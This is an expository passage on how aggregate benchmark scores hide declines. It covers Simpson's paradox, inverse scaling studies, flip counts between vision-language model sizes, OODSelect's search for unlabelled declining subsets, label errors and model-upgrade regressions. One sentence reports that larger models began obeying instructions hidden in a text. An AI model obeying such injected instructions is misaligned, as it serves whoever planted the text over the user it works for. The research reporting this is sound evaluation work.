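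Dropping skipped items also creates the imbalance that a reversal needs. In the full benchmark, models A and B are given the same number of hard items, so model and difficulty are unrelated. But the items B attempts are mostly easy.

Testers can avoid this by counting skipped items as wrong, which gives B 46%. If an item was skipped because a server connection failed, it is fairer to run it again. Testers can also compare the models separately on easy and hard items, but this works only if the hard items that B skipped were no harder than the ones it tried. If B skipped the 400 hardest, its 35% comes from an easier set than A's 40%, and the true gap is larger than five points. Testers could measure that gap by comparing both models on the 100 hard items that B attempted.

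If somebody doesn't know whether an item was easy or hard, 76.7% is still the right estimate of the chance that B's answer is correct. Pearl makes the same distinction between seeing and doing. A patient who is known to have taken the drug is more likely to recover, since that patient is probably a man, but this is no reason to give anyone the drug.

B's caution may also have some value, since it gives 140 wrong answers to A's 350. If a right answer scores one point and a blank scores zero, B comes out ahead once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.9 points. However, this advantage comes from B's policy of skipping items. If A skipped the same number of hard items and kept its accuracy, it would have 490 right answers and 110 wrong ones, which is more right and fewer wrong than B.

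Analysts sometimes have good reason to split results by a variable even when the factor they are studying affects it. Sex may have influenced which departments Berkeley's applicants chose, and under the usual rule, analysts would then avoid splitting by department. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone investigating discrimination in admissions wants to know how departments treated the men and women who applied to them. That treatment is only part of the total effect of sex, and isolating it requires the split. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how accurately a model answers the items it attempts has to look at only those items, with the difficulty matched.

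Scores for separate groups can also mislead. The average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, yet it fell in every group of students with the same school grades. The group averages fell because schools had begun to give higher grades, which moved the best students in each group into the group above, not because students had become weaker. Benchmark categories carry the same risk if they depend on the models' answers, as the clusters in HARMONY do. A model could score lower in every cluster because items had moved between clusters.

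### Objections to the causal account

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, reject Pearl's causal explanation of why people find reversals surprising. They describe two bags of marbles, in each of which the big marbles are more often red than the small ones. Pouring both bags into one box can reverse the pattern, so that the small marbles are more often red. This is just as surprising, although it involves no causation. In their survey of university students, only 12% correctly answered that the pattern in the separate groups does not determine the pattern in the total. Their dispute with Pearl is about psychology, and they deliberately leave open what an analyst should do about a reversal.

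Aris Spanos raises the more practical problem that in many of the standard examples, the observed frequencies may not reflect the underlying probabilities. The hard-item scores for models A and B may have this problem. B attempted only 100 hard items, so the standard error of the five-point gap (its typical size from chance alone) is about 5.3 points, and B may be no worse than A on these items. On the easy items, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the same five-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

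## Subtasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models in a family usually get higher benchmark totals than smaller ones. When performance on a task gets worse as models become larger or use more compute, researchers call it inverse scaling. A rising total can hide this decline if the task is only one category of the benchmark. Researchers first found inverse scaling in tasks designed to expose it, and later looked for it in the categories of ordinary benchmarks.

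### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Entrants tested their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to exclude tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family. They awarded only third prizes, mainly because many tasks did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in real use.

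The organisers also paid people to check the answer keys, because a wrong key produces inverse scaling by itself. A better model gives the true answer more often, so it matches a wrong key less often. The checkers agreed with the keys on at least 98% of the sampled items in every winning task.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. In the task Memo Trap, for example, a model must complete a quote beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy", but larger models are more likely to continue with "fonder". Larger models may also imitate human mistakes in their training data, such as errors in logic. Third, they may solve an easier task that resembles the real one. When the question in NeQA is what a beagle is not, and the choices are "dog" and "pigeon", small models guess, while larger ones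 tend to choose "dog" because they can identify what a beagle is but miss the "not". Finally, the worked examples in a prompt can mislead models. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten bets that turned out as the odds suggested, followed by a question about whether it was right to take a bet that did not.

Accuracy on Modus Tollens, a logic task, fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones, one of the steepest declines. The larger models may simply have changed their default answer from "Yes" to "No", since the right answer to every item is "Yes". A similar change in GPT-4's default answer caused its accuracy to drop on the test made only of prime numbers.

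### Declines that reversed in a larger model

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google trained it with about five times as much compute as the contest's largest models. As model size increased, accuracy kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose again on six (a U-shaped trend) and improved on one.

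Wei and colleagues suggest that a U shape has three stages. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and give its answer, which is wrong. Large models can do the real task. The researchers did not test this explanation. (A U could also arise if accuracy on a task's easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions.)

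PaLM's average score over ten of the tasks was also U-shaped, but Wei and colleagues still classed three of the ten as inverse scaling, so the upturn in the average hid tasks on which performance had not recovered.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks, so a U shape does not mean that the largest model did best. GPT-4 later got nearly everything right on Modus Tollens but did worse on Memo Trap than any GPT-3 model. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, models showed the opposite pattern, improving up to a certain size and then getting worse as they began to obey the hidden instructions.

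How performance changes with model size also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to it, the scaling curves for the four tasks on which larger models had still done worse became U-shaped or flat.

### More training and longer reasoning

A single model can also get worse at a task during training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. The largest model got worse on 8 of 12 tasks. On five of those, larger models lost accuracy faster during training. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known for inverse scaling, so 8 of 12 is not an estimate of how often this happens across tasks in general.

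Reasoning models can use more compute without further training by writing more intermediate steps before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which this lowers accuracy. In one, the user says they have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits they have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy rose when it was asked to reason more on versions that used snippets of computer code as the distraction.

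Long reasoning may be a result of confusion as well as a cause, since DeepSeek R1 may have written more when it was already confused. Gema and colleagues set no reasoning length for R1, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. They did not see this pattern when they requested a particular length in the prompt.

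Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with long reasoning, so they did not reveal the problem. Performance on the contest's tasks also hardly fell with longer reasoning, so the failures that come with larger models seem to differ from those that come with longer reasoning. On tests of safety-related behaviour, most models were stable across reasoning lengths, according to a LessWrong summary of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

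Similarly, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning does not help on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, training can sometimes remove the decline. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning before training. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35–40 tokens of reasoning.

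### Nineteen models on ordinary benchmarks

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in benchmarks not designed to cause it. They tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) and ranged from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes and usually asked for only the answer.

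Most total scores rose with model size. On the benchmark MMT-Bench, Qwen3-VL's total rose at every step, from 60.2% for the 2-billion-parameter (2B) model to 73.3% for the 235B model. But in the autonomous driving category, the 235B model did worse than all five smaller ones. It scored 3.6 points higher than the 30B model overall but 23 points lower on driving. In one example, the 2B model correctly identified a traffic light as red, while the 235B model identified it as yellow. Driving makes up 100 of MMT-Bench's 3,127 questions, so the 23-point loss lowered the total by only 0.7 points.

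The total score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, hid even more. It rose from 66.4% for Qwen3-VL's 4B model to 66.7% for its 32B model, while accuracy fell by 22 points in Jigsaw, 16.5 in Multi-view Reasoning, 15.2 in Forensic Detection and 8.2 in Object Localization. The 32B model got 85 fewer questions right in these four categories but about 90 more in the other ten.

### Counting flips

To compare two models from the same family, Saxena and colleagues count flips, which are questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. FlipInv is the number that only the smaller model gets right, and FlipNorm is the number that only the larger model gets right. The difference is the smaller model's net advantage:

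Net = FlipInv − FlipNorm

Their strongest case is Jigsaw, where a model must choose which of two pieces completes a picture. Qwen3-VL's 4B model got 84% of the 150 questions right, and its 30B model got 60%:

| Jigsaw questions | 30B right | 30B wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 | 126 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| All | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The smaller model won 45 flips and lost 9, for a Net of 36. Dividing Net by the number of questions gives the difference in accuracy, which here is 36/150, or 24 percentage points.

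McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a result. It ignores the 96 questions on which the models were both right or both wrong, because those do not favour either. If the two models were equally good, each of the 54 flips would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least 45 heads in 54 tosses:

p = Σ C(54, k)/2⁵⁴ for k from 45 to 54

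Here C(54, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. The result is about 0.00000036, or one in 2.7 million.

Two comparisons can have the same net but differ in how strong the evidence is. In analog electronics, InternVL3.5's 1B model won five flips against the 2B model and lost none. In epidemiology, the 14B model won 61 flips against the 30B model and lost 56. The smaller model's net is 5 in both cases, but if the two models were equally good, the smaller one would do at least this well by chance about 3% of the time in the first comparison and about 36% of the time in the second.

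### Cases in every family

Saxena and colleagues count a comparison as a case of inverse scaling if the category has at least 20 questions and Net is at least 5. They compared every pair of models within each family in every category with at least 20 questions. Of these 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) were cases of inverse scaling. Cases occurred in all four families and on all eight benchmarks. The rate was highest on BLINK, at 14.4%, and lowest on ScienceQA, at 1.2%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons.

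Thirteen categories had cases in at least three families. Five belong to BLINK, and the others include organic chemistry, thermodynamics and autonomous driving. Multi-view Reasoning had cases in all four families.

Some of the "larger" models are larger only in total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses just part of its parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. The 30B model in the Jigsaw example uses only 3 billion per token, fewer than the 4B model it was compared with. When Saxena and colleagues compared only dense models, they still found 193 cases in 5,550 comparisons, or 3.5%, almost the same rate as before. Eight categories still had cases in at least three families. Dense models also decline on Jigsaw. Qwen3-VL's 4B model beat the 32B one by 44 flips to 11, and Molmo 2's 4B model beat the 8B one by 43 to 12.

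Models in one family can differ in training data, fine-tuning and image processors as well as size. For example, Qwen3-VL's 4B and 32B models have different image processors, while Molmo 2's two models use the same type. The study compares released models, so its results cannot show that size alone caused a decline.

### How many cases could be chance

The number of cases is weak evidence by itself. If every pair of models were equally good, up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons would pass a 5% test by chance. Saxena and colleagues found 133 that did. The larger model is usually better, so lucky wins for the smaller one should be rarer than 520, and some of the 133 may well be real, but the count does not show that any of them are.

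The strongest cases are better evidence. After a correction for the total number of comparisons, 16 remain significant. By the same standard, the larger model does significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. Correcting for only the 375 cases would leave 54 significant, but this is too lenient because the researchers had already selected those cases for their high Net.

The published flip counts are enough to identify the 16:

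| Family | Category | Significant comparisons | Strongest comparison | Flips won and lost by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Jigsaw | 2 | 4B and 30B | 45 and 9 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multi-view Reasoning | 2 | 8B and 32B | 38 and 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Autonomous driving | 3 | 30B and 235B | 23 and 0 |
| InternVL3.5 | Forensic Detection | 4 | 2B and 30B | 30 and 0 |
| InternVL3.5 | Celebrity | 1 | 8B and 14B | 31 and 6 |
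| InternVL3.5 | Cross-image matching | 1 | 14B and 30B | 21 and 2 |
| Gemma 3 | Basic economic principles | 1 | 4B and 27B | 31 and 3 |
| Gemma 3 | Particle motion and energy | 1 | 12B and 27B | 18 and 0 |
| Molmo 2 | Jigsaw | 1 | 4B and 8B | 43 and 12 |

Only Jigsaw appears in two families. All four comparisons in Forensic Detection also involve the same weak model, InternVL3.5's 30B, and all three in autonomous driving involve another, Qwen3-VL's 235B.

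Replication across families weakens at higher thresholds. The number of categories with cases in at least three families falls from 13 to 4 when the minimum Net rises from 5 to 10, and to zero when it rises to 20.

Results in small categories may also fail to recur on new questions. On 29 MMMU questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 62.1% for the 38B model to 27.6% for the 241B model. The larger model missed ten questions that the smaller one got right, and got none right that the smaller one missed. MMMU's test set has another 364 questions on this subject, and on those no InternVL3.5 model got at least five more right than a larger one did.

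Declines are rarest between the smallest and largest models in a family. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by a Net of at least 5 in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Five were in Gemma 3, four in Qwen3-VL and none in InternVL3.5. In most of the affected categories, accuracy rises and falls several times as models get larger, so the declines look more like weaknesses of individual models than a steady effect of size.

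### Scores at and below guessing

A smaller model can outscore a larger one without being good at the task. Saxena and colleagues reran six of their ten strongest cases, and in three of them the smaller model was only about as accurate as guessing. Multi-view Reasoning, for example, has two-choice questions about whether a camera moved left or right. Qwen3-VL's 2B and 8B models both scored 51.9% on them, and the 32B model scored 24.1%. In Forensic Detection, which has four choices, InternVL3.5's 2B model scored 23.5% and the 30B model scored 2.3%.

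In these categories, the larger models score so far below guessing that they seem to make the same mistake repeatedly, as medium-sized models do in Wei and colleagues' explanation of the U shape. They have not lost a skill that the smaller models had. Jigsaw is different because a score of 84% on two-choice questions is far above guessing.

Default answers may explain one of the cases in Multi-view Reasoning. Only Molmo 2's 4B model was right on 73 questions, and only the 8B model was right on 58, so the two disagreed on 131 of 133 questions. This would happen if one model nearly always chose the first answer and the other the second. As in the prime-number test, the gap between their scores would then depend mainly on how often each answer was correct. Without this pair, Multi-view Reasoning would have cases in three families instead of four.

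The order of the answers also affects the result. In the rerun, Qwen3-VL's 4B model beat the 32B model on Jigsaw by 40 flips to 10. Swapping the two answers in every question changed the result to 29 to 20. If the models were equally good, the 4B model would still lead by at least that much about one time in eight. The other five cases kept a Net of at least 18 in every order.

### Step-by-step prompts and a check of the errors

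Saxena and colleagues also tested whether the larger models failed because they had to answer without reasoning. They reran both models in all 375 cases with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks a model to think step by step. The median Net fell from 8 to 0. Net stayed at 5 or more in 96 cases, and the larger model moved ahead by at least 5 in 101. With the new prompt, the larger models got 43.5% of the questions right that only the smaller ones had got right before.

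Not all of this improvement came from better reasoning. The smaller models became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases, which also lowered Net. The researchers also reran only comparisons they had selected for a high Net, so some of the advantage would probably have disappeared with any new prompt.

The cases that remained mostly involved perception. On BLINK, 42.1% of cases remained, compared with 7.6% on MMMU's test set of university-level questions. Step-by-step reasoning may help less when a model has misread the image. On one question, Qwen3-VL's 235B model had to compare the colours of two points. It placed both on a sofa, although one was on the wall, and then reasoned correctly from that mistake.

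Faulty answer keys explain only a minority of the flips. Three of the researchers examined 127 questions that the smaller model had got right and the larger one wrong. By majority vote, they judged 84.3% to be real errors by the larger model and 15.7% to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They had included extra questions that an AI judge had flagged as faulty, so the share of real errors among all such flips may be higher. They did not examine questions that the larger model had got right and the smaller one wrong. Larger models would make some real errors even if they were just as good as smaller ones, so the check supports the answer keys but doesn't show that performance in any category truly declined.

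### Do larger models write too much?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) argues that large language models fail on some questions because their answers are too long. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, then selected the 115 problems on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) beat large ones (at least 70 billion) by more than five points on average. Small models scored 66.1% on these problems and large ones scored 41.5%.

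A gap was certain, because Hakim used the same answers to select the problems and to measure the difference. Hakim's description of the method mentions ten small and eleven large models. If each model had an independent 60% chance of solving each problem, the small models would lead by more than five points on about 40% of the problems by luck alone, and their average lead on those would be about 20 points. Hakim's list of models, however, contains 19 small ones and four large ones. With those numbers, the average lead would be about 25 points, as big as the gap in the study.

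This shows that selection can create a gap of this size between equally good models. It doesn't estimate how much of Hakim's gap is luck, because large models did better on 715 of the problems and real models tend to fail on the same questions. A fairer test would select the problems using some of the models and measure the gap on others.

To test the effect of length, Hakim asked seven of the models for brief answers to the 115 problems. The large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap narrowed from 44.2 points to 14.8. Hakim calls this reduction an upper bound, because the four large models in the experiment had unusually large deficits. Selection may also have exaggerated it, because the problems were chosen for the large models' failures, and almost any change of prompt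 would probably help them there. Hakim did not try a different prompt that still allowed long answers.

The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. The standard multiple-choice prompt gave no instructions about format, while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence. The grading program marked an answer wrong if it found no choice in it, and answers were limited to 512 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from answers being easier to grade. Hakim checked 200 random answers and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but grading failures could be more common on the problems that large models got wrong.

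The results for BoolQ fit this explanation. Its standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and it was the only benchmark where brief prompts did not narrow the gap, which rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim argues that longer answers are useful on BoolQ because its questions require a model to combine several sentences of a passage. Yet BoolQ was also the only benchmark where answers to the selected problems were significantly longer than answers to the others.

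With brief prompts, the large models led by 7.7 points on a mathematics benchmark and 15.9 points on a science benchmark, but these results come from only 13 and 11 problems, respectively.

Long answers probably don't explain most of the cases in Saxena and colleagues' study where larger models did worse, because the standard prompts usually asked for just a letter or a short answer. Asking for longer answers there raised the larger models' accuracy by 5.2 points on average.

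## Finding declining subsets that carry no label

BLINK's Jigsaw questions had a label, so breaking the total down by category showed that some larger models did worse on them. A decline can also affect items that don't match any published category. In a test of wildlife photographs sorted by species, for example, a new model may get worse at photographs of any animal taken in the dark. If it improves enough on the daylight photographs, its score still rises for every species. Researchers can look for such groups in the models' answers, much as HARMONY clusters items without labels, but a search through thousands of items can also find groups that appear to decline only by chance.

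### Accuracy on the line

Most research on unlabelled subsets concerns models applied to data unlike their training data, such as a model trained on one hospital's X-rays and used at another. Researchers call new data from the training source in-distribution and data from elsewhere out-of-distribution.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared their scores on familiar and shifted data. On most datasets, models that scored higher on familiar data also did so on shifted data, and the scores lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in scores on CIFAR-10.2, a newer recreation of the test. Where this pattern holds, the model that scores best on familiar data is also the one to choose for a new setting.

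The fit is closest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on a standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a trade-off on the same dataset. Among models with the same early training, higher accuracy on the new hospital's slides often went with lower accuracy on familiar ones. The trade-off disappeared when they plotted models with different early training together and kept only those whose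 final layer had trained equally long. They found trade-offs on four of five other datasets too, and argue that earlier studies missed them because the models tested were too similar.

A rising line can also hide a group that gets worse. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models per dataset on data in which one group was much larger than the other. Some of the datasets contained a misleading clue, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. On these datasets, within some ranges of models, minority accuracy consistently fell as majority accuracy rose. The familiar test data were 90% majority and 10% minority, and the shifted data were half and half. If majority accuracy rises by 1 point and minority accuracy falls by 0.5 points, total accuracy still rises by 0.85 points on the familiar data and 0.25 points on the shifted data.

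### How OODSelect searches for a subset

Liang and colleagues knew the groups in advance. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that looks for declining groups without labels for them.

They first train between 710 and 4,200 models on the familiar data, varying the architecture, starting weights and training settings. They then measure each model's accuracy on new items of the familiar kind and record which shifted items it gets right.

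Next, they fix a subset size S and look for the S shifted items on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. There are far too many subsets to try them all. Instead, each item j gets a number s_j between 0 (left out) and 1 (selected), and an optimiser adjusts all these numbers gradually to minimise

corr(x, y_s) + λ × (S − Σ s_j)²

Here x is the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data and y_s is the list of their accuracies on the selected items, both on the probit scale. The second term penalizes selecting too many or too few items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A correlation near −1 means that the better a model is on familiar data, the worse it does on the selected items.

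Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models for this search, 20% to choose the best settings, and the remaining 20%, which were not used to select the items, to calculate the correlations they report. They also compare each subset with two others of the same size, one drawn at random and one containing the items that models most often get wrong. The second comparison is meant to show whether OODSelect has merely collected hard items.

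### What it found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a subset as declining if the correlation is −0.3 or lower. These are the largest such subsets they report:

| Shifted data | Items | Largest declining subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
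| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

(For the 55,000 X-rays, the paper's main text gives −0.60 and its appendix −0.46.)

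The last column is included because a few unusual models can dominate an ordinary correlation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so outliers affect it less. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, but for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. If both correlations must be −0.3 or lower, the largest qualifying subset they tested shrinks to 15,000 slides (10%) for hospital 5 and 20 drawings for the sketches.

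Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Neither end of that range supports such a strong statement. The 6% comes from the sketches, and on the 55,000 X-rays behind the 75%, better models only tended to do worse. But on a smaller subset of 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the new hospital's total, both correlations were −0.99, so the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed.

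Among the wildlife photographs, OODSelect tended to leave out pictures like those in the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. It selected pictures of partly hidden bobcats and pictures taken with an infrared camera. A model that relies on daylight scenery would gain accuracy on the pictures left out and lose accuracy on those selected.

The X-ray subset is harder to describe. About 39% of its X-rays show no abnormal finding, almost the same as the 38% in the full set, so the subset doesn't consist of only one of the two possible answers. A group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs is more common in the subset (68% against 61%), but the difference is too small for a category based on those conditions to have revealed it.

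### Why the rest must rise steeply

The arithmetic of masking applies here too, with slopes in place of changes. Let w be the subset's share of the shifted items. Fit a straight line to the models' raw accuracies, with familiar data on the horizontal axis and shifted data on the vertical. The slope β is the number of points gained on shifted data for each extra point on familiar data, and it equals the covariance of the two accuracies divided by the variance of the first. Each model's accuracy on all shifted items is a weighted average of its accuracies on the subset and on the rest, and covariances combine with the same weights, so

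β_total = w × β_subset + (1 − w) × β_rest

If a subset with 77% of the items loses 0.2 points of accuracy for each point gained on familiar data, the remaining 23% must gain about 0.67 points to keep the total from falling. For the total to gain 0.5 points per familiar point, the remaining items must gain about 2.8. Across models whose familiar accuracies span 20 points, accuracy on those items would have to rise by 57 points. A span of 40 points would require a rise of 114 points, which is impossible.

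Correlations do not average in this way. Take three models and a shifted test whose two halves behave differently:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 70% | 80% | 90% | | |
| Declining half | 51% | 50% | 49% | −0.1 | −1 |
| Other half | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| All shifted data | 50.5% | 60% | 69.5% | 0.95 | 1 |

The total's slope of 0.95 is the average of the two halves' slopes, −0.1 and 2. The total's correlation is 1, although the average of the halves' correlations is 0. The declining half hardly affects the total because its scores vary little.

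A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. In this example, a correlation of −1 corresponds to a loss of only two points, so the correlations from OODSelect do not show how much accuracy the better models lose. On the probit scale, even the slopes no longer combine exactly, because the probit of an average is not the average of the probits.

### Would a search always find a bad subset?

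OODSelect chooses items by the models' answers, as Hakim did with the 115 problems, so it too could find a large decline where there is none. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a large declining subset need not exist, and that one produced by chance would not show a decline in models not used in the search. The second point is persuasive, because a correlation of −0.99 across new models, on 30,000 X-rays, can't be an accident of how the first models answered. Related models may share quirks, so the researchers also ran a version that used each family of architectures, such as ResNets, in either the search or the final test, but not both. The correlations changed in strength, but the X-rays still showed a decline.

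The comparison with hard items is less convincing. Randomly chosen subsets kept a positive correlation, as expected, and subsets of the most-missed items usually had a correlation near zero. For many small subsets it was exactly zero, probably because every model got every item wrong, so there was no variation to correlate. Some larger sets of hard items did show a decline, and for hospital 5, picking hard slides worked better than OODSelect at finding one. The 2,500 most-missed slides from that hospital had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with +0.26 for the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

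A more basic limit is that the held-out models were tested on the same items. OODSelect produces a list of items but no rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs on it. A stronger test would find a subset in half of the items, describe it, and check whether the description also picks out declining items in the other half. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models write such descriptions but found them unreliable; one described the selected sketches as "extreme weather conditions".

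The answer key may also cause part of a decline. The hospitals in the X-ray data follow different labelling guidelines. If the new hospital labels borderline cases differently, a model that has learned the old convention well will score worse on them than a model that has learned it badly. Comparing the subset with hard items does not rule out this explanation, because the disagreement between the hospitals' labels is systematic.

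*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows how much correcting labels can change the ranking of models. Human reviewers checked suspicious labels in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and identified 1,428 images with a clear correct label that differed from the original. On these images, the model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last-ranked model rose to first. The ranking on the full corrected test hardly changed, since these images made up only 2.9% of it. Selection may explain some of the reversal, because labels were flagged as suspicious when a model called ResNet-50 disagreed with them. This favours ResNet-50 and models like it, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

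Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. In a simple experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the training data had noisy labels and irrelevant features, and models trained on more of it made fewer errors on familiar data but more errors on shifted data.

The subsets also depend on which models the researchers test. When Salaudeen and colleagues gave the selected items to vision-language models that they had not trained on the familiar data, accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every dataset they list. They caution that this does not make the models robust, since the familiar data may also have been new to the models, or the models may have seen all of it in training. In their conference abstract, they write that accuracy on the line "can be" a result of pooling different items. In another version of the abstract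 they write "often", which is harder to justify from seven test sets.

### Random flips and consistent declines

A company that builds on a commercial language model faces a simpler version of this problem when it switches to a newer model. It can count flips, as in the comparisons between model sizes, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times. They call a change on a question reliable if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

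Reliable improvements and declines occurred together in every comparison:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total (points) | Questions that improved | Questions that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
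| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Grouping scores by the published labels would not have revealed many of these declines. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose on the easy, medium and hard questions, yet it fell reliably on 25 of the 500 questions.

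Asking each question once would have been a poor way to find the declines. Xu and Wu drew one answer per question and model at random, across these six comparisons and three direct ones between GPT-5.4 and Sol. They found 175 flips from right to wrong, but only 87 were on questions that had reliably declined. Another 26 were on questions whose accuracy had hardly changed, 54 on unclear cases, and 8 on questions that had reliably improved. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable declines.

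As a check, Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between models 1,000 times, and their method flagged no changes in at least 95% of the shuffles. Some flagged changes may still be false, since their correction allows about 5% to be, or up to 23 of the 457 changes in both directions. They chose benchmarks on which the models often gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the rates are probably higher than on easier tests.

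A consistent decline may matter to some users and not to others. On IFBench, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when the grader ignored small differences in format. The change would cause problems for a program that needs an exact format, but a person reading the answers might never notice it.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found hidden changes in accuracy by changing only the prompt. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each benchmark question and compared 20 answers with 20 answers to the question alone. GPT-4.1's total score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by no more than 0.1 points. But its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by 4.3 points on average, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

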